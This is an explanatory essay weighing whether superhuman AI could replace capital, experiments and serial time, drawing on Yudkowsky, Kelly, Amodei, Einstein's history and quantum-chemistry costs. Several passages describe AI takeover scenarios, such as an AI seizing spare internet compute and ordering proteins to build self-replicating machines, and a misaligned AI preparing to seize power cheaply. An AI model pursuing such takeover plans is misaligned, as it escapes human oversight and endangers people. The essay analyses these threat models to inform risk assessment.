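# Whether superhuman intelligence can replace capital and physical experiments

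## What exactly is in dispute?

A superhuman intelligence is an AI system that reasons better and faster than the best human experts in nearly every field. People who expect such systems disagree about how much one could achieve in the physical world with little money and few chances to test its ideas. Some writers on AI risk hold that it could skip most of the costly trial and error by reasoning from existing data and simulating the rest. Others reply that progress in medicine, materials or energy depends on experiments, tools and time, which reasoning alone cannot replace.

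The answer affects how dangerous a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, would be. If intelligence can replace capital and experiments, such an AI could prepare to seize power quickly and cheaply, as in the low-resource takeover scenario of the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Otherwise, it would need a large budget and a long time, and people would have more chances to notice.

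Two results from 2026 show that some fields depend on the physical world much more than others. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it for months with Anthropic's model Claude, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. About a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof. Nobody had to make or measure anything outside a computer.

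Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the enzyme the drug targets and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate molecule. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* (2026). Researchers then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers, and afterwards ran a 12-week trial with 71 patients. The current trial, described in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026), is to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each of them for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a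 dose. The trial's main measure is how much lung capacity a patient loses in a year, so each patient's result takes a year.

A mind that could predict that result with confidence would not need the trial to learn it, though regulators would still require one. The two camps disagree about whether any mind could make such predictions from existing data.

### Money, tests and waiting

Intelligence might replace three different things, and people debating the subject often treat them as one. Capital is money and the lasting things it buys, such as laboratories, factories, instruments and computer chips. A physical experiment obtains new information by acting on or measuring the material world. Serial time is the time taken by steps that must happen one after another, so working in parallel cannot shorten it.

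The need for capital and the need for physical experiments are separate in practice. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took no physical experiment, but it did take months of work, as well as capital in the form of the chips that ran Claude. In the rentosertib trial, more money might make it possible to recruit the 320 patients sooner, but the last one to enrol would still take the drug for 52 weeks.

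Using less of one resource can also mean using more of another. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger from superhuman AI. The supplement lists ways for a fast thinker to get around slow tests, such as running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel instead of a slow, reliable one, or taking the ten best guesses and building a complicated device that works whichever of them is true. Both save time but probably cost more money, so they may not help an AI that has no money.

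What remains is called a bottleneck, an input or step that limits the whole process so that more of everything else adds little. The supplement gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour spent in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the ride to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop stays the same, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

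Finding out how to build something is also different from building it. Someone who predicts that AI will "solve" fusion may mean that it will produce a correct reactor design, or that a reactor will be built, which requires manufacturing and assembling the parts. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the other. But finding something out sometimes requires building first. Physicists, for example, cannot collect data from a larger particle collider until one exists.

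### Three positions

A small sum makes the positions easier to compare. Suppose a project needs *H* years of thinking at human speed, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast. It also needs *N* rounds of experiment, each of which takes *d* years and must wait for the round before, and finally *B* years of construction. The total time is then

*T* = *H*/*s* + *N* × *d* + *B*

The sceptical position is that only the thinking speeds up, so *s* rises and everything else stays roughly the same. The middle position is that *N* and *d* also fall, because a better thinker needs fewer experiments and finds faster ones, but neither reaches zero. The strong position is that *N* is close to zero, because the AI can work out beforehand what nearly all the experiments would have shown.

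A hypothetical project needs four years of thinking, twelve half-year rounds of experiments and a year of construction, for a total of eleven years. If only the thinking becomes a hundred times as fast, the project still takes about seven years. If it also needs only four rounds of experiments, of three months each, it takes about two. With no experiments, it takes a little over one year, nearly all of it construction. The claim about experiments does not cover construction, so eliminating that year as well would require a separate argument.

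Money affects the sum indirectly. A laboratory that can afford to try fifty candidates in each round instead of one may need fewer rounds.

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly quotes and argues against an old scenario that illustrates the strong position. Its proponents believed in a "Singularity", a point at which self-improving machines would solve technical problems in rapid succession. In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours, it works out how to design artificial proteins that fold into the shapes it wants. It then emails rush orders to laboratories that make such molecules. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that, when mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build more advanced machines. The AI orders the proteins without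 running any experiments, and it pays only the price of the order because other people own the laboratories that make them. The scenario therefore makes claims about both experiments and capital, and it depends on the molecules working at the first attempt.

A more recent argument for the strong position comes from physics. In *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a 2026 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the best known laws of physics fit on a postcard, and argued that once experiments have established those laws, further experiments are mostly a way to save computation. Others answered that the laws give no starting point, because nobody could work out from them alone what a dog is or how biology happened to turn out on Earth. The writer of a further reply accepted this and called it impractical to solve biology by simulating a human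 body from fundamental physics, but still expected an AI to need far fewer experiments than people do.

This retreat towards a middle position is common. In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a smart enough reasoner can sometimes learn what it needs from existing data. They grant that even very intelligent reasoners must occasionally wait for results, and that waiting probably becomes the bottleneck for a fast enough mind. But they conclude that the need for experiments constrains an AI much less than most people would guess. In terms of the sum, they are betting that *N* and *d* are both small, and smaller than they look.

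Sceptics call the opposing view "thinkism", Kelly's term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He thought it came from confusing intelligence with work. His main examples were curing cancer and prolonging life. He argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it does not contain enough of the right data. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years of what he called calendar time. Without a collider, he wrote, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". Kelly allowed that people would one day run fast computer simulations of a cell, but said they would still have to check them against real cells, which would take as long as the cells' own processes take.

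The essay is less extreme than its slogan. Kelly had no doubt that a superhuman AI would accelerate science, hoped the acceleration would be significant, and thought the AI would ask questions that no human would ask. But he denied that discoveries would come in the minute, hour, day or even year after it appeared. He did not estimate how much faster science would go, so readers cannot tell how far his view is from the middle position.

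### Amodei's framework

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the fullest statement of the middle position. Amodei trained as a biologist and runs Anthropic. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. It has no body, but it can order materials, direct people and operate laboratory equipment through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

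Amodei rejects two extreme views. The first is that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He responds that there are physical limits on building hardware and running biological experiments. The second is that data or social factors limit progress so tightly that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He names the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised this worry, though he doubts that they fully hold the view. He responds that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it.

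Between the extremes he proposes a way of asking the question. Economists speak of the marginal returns to labour, land or capital, meaning how much one more unit of an input adds when the others stay fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring another pilot. Amodei wants people to ask in the same way about the marginal returns to intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and over what period? (Economists also have a number for how easily one input replaces another, the elasticity of substitution.) He lists five factors that could become limiting once intelligence is plentiful:

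1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machines run at their own pace, and scientists often need many experiments in sequence, each building on the last.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
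3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so that an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead.
4. Constraints from humans, such as laws on clinical trials, the behaviour of governments and people's reluctance to change their habits.
5. Physical laws, which limit how fast anything can travel, how many transistors fit reliably on a chip and how little energy a computation can use.

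The fourth item applies differently to a misaligned AI. Amodei writes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done, and he leaves misaligned AI to discussions of risk. A misaligned AI might ignore the rules on clinical trials, but it would still have to wait for the patients' lungs to respond.

Amodei's list does not include money. His AI starts with a lot of capital, since the computers that trained it are available to run its copies, so the framework is more useful on experiments and serial time than on capital. He does touch on funding in biology, where he says successful projects were often "scrappy", or afterthoughts that nobody expected much from. He takes this as a sign that ingenuity matters as well as concentrated resources. This is some evidence that a clever group can start with little money, but less evidence of what the group would spend later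 to turn a discovery into a treatment.

The five factors may limit an AI less over time as it finds ways around some of them. It might invent a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, build an instrument that supplies missing data, or help reform the clinical trial system. Amodei therefore expects these factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first and less and less later, though some of them never disappear.

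For biology, he estimates that discoveries such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR could come at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doesn't expect more because some discoveries must come before others and experiments take time. Researchers have to repeat experiments and hardware designs some "irreducible" number of times to learn what nobody can deduce. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the average pace in the first case is at least as high. He doubts that so much progress could come within the first year, because a fixed delay must pass before a great deal of work can be done in parallel.

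Critics on LessWrong thought Amodei's forecast was too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay, one commenter objected that he seems to assume AIs will be only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for the whole 5 to 10 years, and gives no reason why progress should stop there. Another asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AIs would put more intellectual labour into them than civilisation has put into any topic. A third suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei's essay partly anticipates the first objection. He expects AI to go on improving itself, but thinks each further gain in intelligence will add less because the other factors will limit progress. In a later interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which the 2026 discussion quotes, he said that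 "at some level, you just have to try things."

His critics mostly accept that some experimentation is necessary. They disagree with him about how much, and neither side has measured the smallest number of experiments a given problem requires. That number depends first on how much a more intelligent reader could learn from existing observations.

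## How much can be learned by thinking harder about existing data?

Yudkowsky made his best-known case for learning from very few observations in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). On an alternative Earth, the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, with timing that looks synchronized only from Earth. People treat each change as one binary digit, or bit, of a message. The flickering stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, less data than one uncompressed picture from a cheap webcam.

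People spend the next ten years thinking while they wait for another batch. They work out that the bits form a grid, and that the grid is probably a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. From the second and third batches, they learn how those objects move, and by the fifth almost nothing surprises them. Eventually they learn that the senders are slow and rather stupid beings whose computers are simulating our universe. Humanity works out the senders' biochemistry, breaks into their computers and persuades one of them to mix some vials, which produce tiny machines. All this takes three days of the senders' time. The humans in the story stand for a superhuman AI, and the senders stand for us.

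Yudkowsky concludes from the story that people, even Einstein, extract only a tiny fraction of the information in what they see. He adds, more controversially, that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. In general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, matter curves space and time, and falling objects follow the curves. The theory replaced Newton's, in which masses pull directly on one another with a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

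### What an ideal reasoner would do

Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner follows Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change beliefs. For two competing hypotheses, A and B, the rule is

odds after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true)

Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 against a coin having two heads. A two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to land heads, so each head doubles the odds in its favour. Ten heads in a row make the two possibilities about equally likely, and twenty make the odds about 1,000 to 1 in favour of two heads. Each doubling of the odds is one bit of evidence. A binary digit of data can carry at most one such bit on average, and Yudkowsky accepts this as a hard limit on what anyone can learn, but he thinks people are nowhere near it.

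In *Einstein's Arrogance*, he uses the same arithmetic to explain how Einstein could be sure of his theory before astronomers had tested it on new observations. Picking the right answer out of 100 million candidates takes about 27 bits, since 27 doublings make 134 million. Einstein therefore needed a lot of evidence just to think of the right equations, and it would be a strange coincidence if that evidence were just short of what he needed to believe them. The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists who feel sure of their theories are wrong, and suggested that Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process."

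Bayes' rule does not supply the starting odds. Solomonoff induction, which takes its name from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, sets them by simplicity:

1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what the observer will see.
2. Give a program that is *L* bits long a starting weight of 2^(−*L*), so that each extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations, and use the remaining ones, with their weights, to predict what comes next.

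A theory that takes ten more bits to write down than its rival thus starts out about a thousand times less probable, and needs more than ten bits of evidence to overtake it. The full procedure requires infinite computing power, so nobody can run it. Yudkowsky treats it as an upper limit and would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to it.

The webcam claim is less absurd than it sounds when measured against the ceiling. A single frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about seven million bits, and the basic equations of physics would probably fit into a few thousand. But a program that reproduces the frame must specify the camera, the lighting and every blemish on the apple, as well as the law of gravity. Most of the seven million bits describe those details, and many of the rest are redundant.

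### The falling apple

In another essay, *Changing the Definition of Science*, Yudkowsky described how a reasoner could get from a falling apple to general relativity. The reasoner notices that the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, invents calculus and generalises to Newton's laws. It then sees that Newton's masses act on each other across empty space, and looks for an explanation in which influences travel from place to place. That leads it to a universal speed limit, and finally to the idea that general relativity "might be worth testing."

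In a 2023 reply, the blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, conceded that the first few frames would teach an AI a great deal, such as that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. But the returns fall off quickly, because frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A better camera does not help if it is pointed at the wrong thing.

The more serious objection is that the falling apple isn't evidence for Newton's theory in particular. The frames show the apple speeding up at a steady rate, which would also happen if the camera were in an accelerating spaceship, or if the ground attracted everything equally. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume an object outside the picture some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in it. Two apples in view would not visibly attract each other. If each weighs 100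 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is less than three trillionths of a newton. With no other forces acting, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, because of an error in converting force to acceleration.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish did measure this kind of attraction in the eighteenth century, but he needed a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

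titotal had also played a trick on readers. The post invites them to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and later reveals that both came from computer graphics software whose code contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's.

Even if the AI has thought of both theories, it could not tell from a webcam video whether Newton's or Einstein's is right. At the Earth's surface, the relative size of general relativity's correction to Newton is roughly *GM*/*rc*², or about 7 parts in 10 billion, where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* and *r* are the Earth's mass and radius, and *c* is the speed of light. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions differ by less than a billionth of a metre, the width of a few atoms. If the webcam spreads a thousand pixels over that metre, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times the difference.

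Averaging over many frames would help, but very slowly. If each frame had a random error of a millimetre, the AI would need about three trillion frames, or 3,000 years of video at 30 frames a second, to gain a single bit of evidence. Even this estimate is optimistic, because from one spot the AI could not distinguish the correction from slightly stronger gravity unless it knew the Earth's mass from some other source.

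So the frames can give someone the idea of general relativity, but they are not evidence for it over its rival. Whenever two hypotheses give the observations the same probability, the fraction in Bayes' rule equals one, and the data leave the odds unchanged, however long anyone thinks about them. A simplicity rule like Solomonoff's might still give one of the two theories higher odds, but it would have done so before the apple fell.

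This refutes only a stronger reading of what Yudkowsky wrote. He said general relativity would be a live hypothesis, "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics." titotal attacks a reading on which the AI would assign Newton's theory a high probability after three frames, and Einstein's a fairly high one after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The weaker reading may well be true, but it would do less to help an AI avoid experiments. The AI would save the years Einstein took to invent the theory, but it would still need the observations that would single it out.

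The LessWrong post *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) offered a program by the Cornell researchers Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson as a proof of concept for the webcam claim. According to BBC Science Focus, the program found laws such as the conservation of momentum and Newton's second law from data on a swinging pendulum. A commenter, Silas Barta, replied that the researchers had done most of the work themselves by choosing heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, supplying positions and velocities instead of raw video, and telling the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Barta compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits of an answer and marvelling when it finds the last. Yudkowsky agreed and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo." By Barta's account, the researchers chose what to measure and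 kept out disturbances, which is much of what experimenters do, so the program's success is little evidence that experimenters can be replaced.

### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein is the closest real case to Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner, and the two sides disagree about how little evidence he had. In *Einstein's Speed*, his fullest account, Yudkowsky writes that Einstein developed general relativity with almost no relevant experimental data except an oddity in Mercury's orbit, and that as far as he knew, Einstein used it only at the end, as a check. On this view, Einstein's data were the known laws of physics, and he worked from what they had in common. He thought that nobody in a closed room should be able to detect the room's absolute motion, even if the room was accelerating. He also took seriously the fact that everything falls at the same rate, which would make sense if falling objects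 were coasting along the straightest available path through curved space and time.

Yudkowsky also claims that Einstein reasoned for years "without making any mistakes that would have required further experimental evidence" to correct. *LLMs can't jump* (2026), by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, describes a messier history. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations by 1913, but discarded them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein then spent two years defending a faulty draft. By the summer of 1915 he knew that the draft could not account for rotation and got Mercury's orbit wrong, and that his argument for its uniqueness was flawed. *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015) likewise calls it a myth that Einstein simply followed beautiful mathematics to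 the answer, and blames him for spreading it.

The observation that helped to correct Einstein was an old one. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun slowly moves around the Sun, and each century it moves about 43 arcseconds (43/3,600 of a degree) further than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy since the nineteenth century and had blamed an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. On 18 November 1915 Einstein announced that his new equations gave the right figure, a week before he presented them in their final form.

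General relativity passed its first test without any new measurements, which is the best historical evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Newton's theory and Einstein's gave the existing data on Mercury's orbit very different probabilities, but no one could compare them until someone had come up with the second theory and calculated its prediction. In such a case, thinking can greatly shift the odds between two theories.

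But Einstein could use these data only because other people had already collected them. The Mercury anomaly came from long and precise work with telescopes. Newton had checked with pendulums that objects of different mass fall alike, to one part in a thousand, and by Einstein's time the physicist Loránd Eötvös had improved this to one part in a billion. An AI limited to a webcam would have none of these results. A real AI could read all of them, and titotal accepts that it would be far less constrained than the one in the post. How much it could learn from existing data depends on whether somebody has already made the relevant measurements.

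### Eight years, or three and a half?

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same history in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They write that testing general relativity on new data took eight years, and that the wait blocked no real progress because the theory was already clearly correct. The test took place during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, when British expeditions photographed stars near the darkened Sun to see whether its gravity had bent their light.

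The eight-year figure is correct only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight. He did not complete general relativity until November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. The 1911 prediction was also wrong. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014) explains that the early calculation gives a deflection of 0.875 arcseconds for light that grazes the Sun, and that the full theory doubles it. The smaller figure follows if light responds to gravity but space-time is not curved, according to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later detractors* (2020).

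Astronomers tried to test the 1911 figure straight away, starting with data they already had. The Berlin astronomer Erwin Finlay-Freundlich asked a colleague, Charles Perrine, whether the bending might show up on eclipse photographs Perrine had taken while searching for planets inside Mercury's orbit. *The first attempts to measure light deflection by the Sun* (2020) recounts this exchange. The old plates did not settle the question, so astronomers had to wait for new eclipses. Perrine went to Brazil in 1912, where it rained. He wrote that he had "suffered a total eclipse instead of observing one," as quoted in *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019). Expeditions to the Crimea in August 1914 also failed. A successful measurement at either eclipse would have counted against Einstein's 1911 figure.

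For the first half of the eight years, therefore, an eclipse measurement could have revealed an error in the prediction. Anyone who trusted the 1911 argument without testing it would have been wrong by a factor of two. A better reasoner might have found the missing half of the deflection by thought alone, as Einstein eventually did, but in 1911 Einstein had no way of knowing it was missing.

The second half supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. By then the theory had explained the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and the new observations were not obviously more trustworthy than the old ones. *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019) describes how one astronomer reported that measurements from the 1918 eclipse definitely ruled out Einstein's value for the bending of light. *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020) describes how scientists were slow to accept the theory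 even after 1919, partly because the measurements were uncertain. Someone who had given the Mercury result its full weight in 1915 would have been right sooner than someone who waited for the eclipses.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and call the rule that "only new observations count" a crutch, needed by a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating. That seems fair for Mercury, since Einstein's equations contained no number that he could adjust to fit. But the rule also protects against trying so many theories that one fits by accident, and a very fast thinker can try far more than people can. Yudkowsky himself calculates in *Einstein's Arrogance* that a test which a wrong theory passes only once in a million times would still leave about a hundred wrong theories out of 100 million. An ideal reasoner would therefore demand more evidence, and would have to collect new data if the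 old data could not supply it.

They also suggest faster tests, such as comparing clocks on satellites with clocks on the ground, which a civilisation with spaceflight could do in less than a day. This would save years of waiting, but only for someone who already has rockets and atomic clocks, so it substitutes capital for serial time. The result would also be evidence against Newton without showing whether Einstein's early theory or his final one was right, because his 1912 theory already predicted that gravity slows clocks. Distinguishing the two would require a different kind of measurement, such as the bending of light or the orbit of Mercury.

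Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers later programmed GPS satellites with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. They take this as an example of building for both possibilities instead of finding out which is true. This approach works well when there are two possibilities and the extra part is cheap. It would have been harder in 1911, when nobody had yet written down the correct theory.

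The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a way to test how much the old data contained. He suggested training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity by itself. The AI would have data on Mercury's orbit and Eötvös's experiments, but no eclipse results. Zahavy expects today's kind of language model to fail because, he argues, Newton's theory fitted the data so well that it left almost no error for a pattern-finder to learn from. But he thinks a model could plausibly derive general relativity if it were given Einstein's assumptions. Even if he is right about language models, the evidence of 1911 might still have been enough for a better reasoner.

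### Answers already in the literature

More recent evidence comes from biology. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024 he put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language models propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). The first was his own unpublished answer, that some of the bacteria pick up tails from viruses and use them to get into new host species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had had access to his computer, which it had not.

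The researchers chose the question because they had already thought about it for over ten years and had recent unpublished experiments to compare the answer with, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. They gave the system the research question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). That material included a 2023 paper in which the team had already reported that these genetic elements steal tails from viruses. The remaining step was to drop the team's assumption that the elements could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published, in different places. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI could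 combine existing information into new knowledge.

The literature contained all or nearly all of the answer, and a good reader could put it together in two days. Google DeepMind reports that having the idea at the start would have saved the team years, but it would not have saved them the full ten. Co-Scientist returned five promising hypotheses, and Penadés knew that the first was correct only because his laboratory had done the experiments.

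In a second case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He chose two and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his showed any benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring. That is a very good result for a system working from existing papers, though five drugs are a tiny sample. The cell tests were still needed to find out which two worked.

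Amodei gives CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, as an older example of an overlooked answer. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could turn it into a general tool for editing genes. He concludes that such discoveries often "could have been made" years earlier, and that more talented researchers would make them faster.

Only some of the 25 years look like time that better thinking could have saved. In the 1980s biologists found an odd, repeating stretch of DNA whose purpose nobody knew. In 2005 researchers compared the segments between the repeats with databases of known DNA and found that some matched viruses, which suggested a defence against infection. This discovery came from existing data, though the databases had been much smaller in the 1980s. Confirming it took an experiment with live bacteria and viruses, published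 in 2007, and identifying the molecules that cut the viral DNA took several more years of laboratory work. A superhuman reader in 1990 might have guessed that the repeats were important, but it is much less clear that it could have designed a gene editor from what was then in print.

In particle physics, Amodei's example of a field short of data, analyzing existing data more intelligently probably would not help much. Suppose two theories of what lies beyond the known particles make the same predictions at the energies today's colliders reach, and differ only at higher ones. Every recorded collision is then equally probable under both, so the records would not change the odds a physicist of any intelligence gives each theory. Thinking harder could still expose a contradiction within one of the theories, or find a neglected measurement on which they disagree. Otherwise, somebody would have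 to build a bigger collider to test which is right.

In chemistry and biology, an AI might be able to calculate an observation it lacks, because physicists already know the laws that govern the atoms in a cell or a drug.

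## How far can known physics be computed instead of tested?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could do all the calculations. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain." *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes him as the most famous defender of the idea that a sufficiently great mind could predict the world.

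Physicists know the forces that govern ordinary matter. Schrödinger's 1926 equation, with corrections for heavy atoms, describes how the electrons in a drug, a battery or a cell behave, and those electrons largely determine which molecules form and what they do. Anyone who could solve the equation for any collection of atoms could predict whether two chemicals would react without having to mix them. Chemists run the reaction because that is far cheaper than calculating it, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out.

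### Solving the equation exactly

The unknown in Schrödinger's equation is the wavefunction. It assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons, and the square of that number's size gives the probability of finding them arranged that way. To put it on a computer, a programmer can divide space into a grid with *K* points in each direction, so that one electron has *K*³ possible positions. Electrons repel one another, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the rest, and the computer has to store a value for every combination. For *N* electrons that makes

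number of values = (*K*³)^*N* = *K*^(3*N*)

titotal, the computational physicist who criticised the webcam claim, applies this to table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. With a coarse grid of ten points in each direction, their wavefunction has 10^84 values, about ten thousand times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are interchangeable, so many of those values repeat, but even without the repeats there would be more of them than there are atoms in the Earth. And that is only the storage. The computer would still have to solve the equation.

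titotal's next example, titanium dioxide, contains a mistake. The post gives its unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout the crystal, 1,000 electrons, and therefore 10^3000 values. Titanium has 22 electrons and oxygen has 8, so one unit of TiO₂ has 38. The unit cell of rutile, the most common form, contains two of these, or 76 electrons, which gives 10^228 values. The correction makes no practical difference, since nobody could store either number.

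Faster computers barely help, because each additional electron multiplies the number of values on this grid by 1,000. A thousandfold increase in computing power therefore allows for only one more electron. This growth rules out brute force for an AI of any intelligence, but physicists have found several shortcuts.

### The price of a good approximation

The most common shortcut is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons around each point in space. On the same grid, the density of the salt unit has 1,000 values instead of the wavefunction's 10^84. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this replacement loses nothing in principle. But nobody knows a usable exact formula for one term in the energy, the exchange-correlation functional,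 which accounts for the intricate ways electrons avoid each other. Researchers have been looking for a better approximation for more than 60 years and now choose among hundreds.

titotal uses the band gap to show how much more computation a more accurate method needs. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, and its width determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. The local density approximation (LDA), the simplest form of DFT, treats the electrons around each point as if they were spread evenly. A more accurate method called GW calculates in detail how the other electrons in the material weaken the repulsion between any two. Computing time grows as *N*³ for LDA and *N*⁴ for GW, where *N* is the number of electrons. With ten times as many electrons, LDA takes 1,000 times as long and GW takes 10,000 times as long.

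titotal supposes that a 128-core computer needs one minute for an LDA calculation with 100 electrons, which is typical of a simple oxide with about ten atoms in its unit cell. (The count leaves out the inner electrons, which hardly affect the result.) If GW takes *N* times as long as LDA, the times are:

| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
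| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Real programs differ in how much work they do per step, so the table illustrates how the work grows and does not predict running times. The work still grows much more slowly than in the exact calculation, where a thousandfold increase in computing power adds only one electron. The same increase would let LDA handle ten times as many electrons, and GW 5.6 times as many.

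titotal then asks how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%, and answers that no current method can do it. The figures come from a 2006 paper by van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev, *Quasiparticle Self-Consistent GW Theory*. Gallium arsenide, a common semiconductor, has a measured gap of 1.52 electronvolts (eV). LDA gives 0.21 eV, a simple version of GW gives 1.29, and the more thorough version that the paper proposes gives 1.77, which is 16% too high. For titanium dioxide the thorough version gives 3.78 eV, against a measured value of about 3.1. Even for diamond, which has a very simple structure, titotal reads an error of 8% from the paper's graph.

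Some of these errors have known causes. The calculation for diamond left out the slight vibration that atoms keep even at absolute zero. Van Schilfgaarde and colleagues note that this vibration lowers diamond's gap by about 0.3 eV, more than half the discrepancy. They also expected their method to overestimate gaps in general, because it ignored the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind.

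Physicists correctly predicted from the equations alone which way the 2006 version would be wrong, which is a real success for theory. Großmann, Thieme and colleagues (2025), in *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory*, compared several methods with measured band gaps and found that the 2006 version's results are about 15% too high. Adding the missing attraction removes the overestimate. Physicists learned from measurements how large the error was and whether the correction worked.

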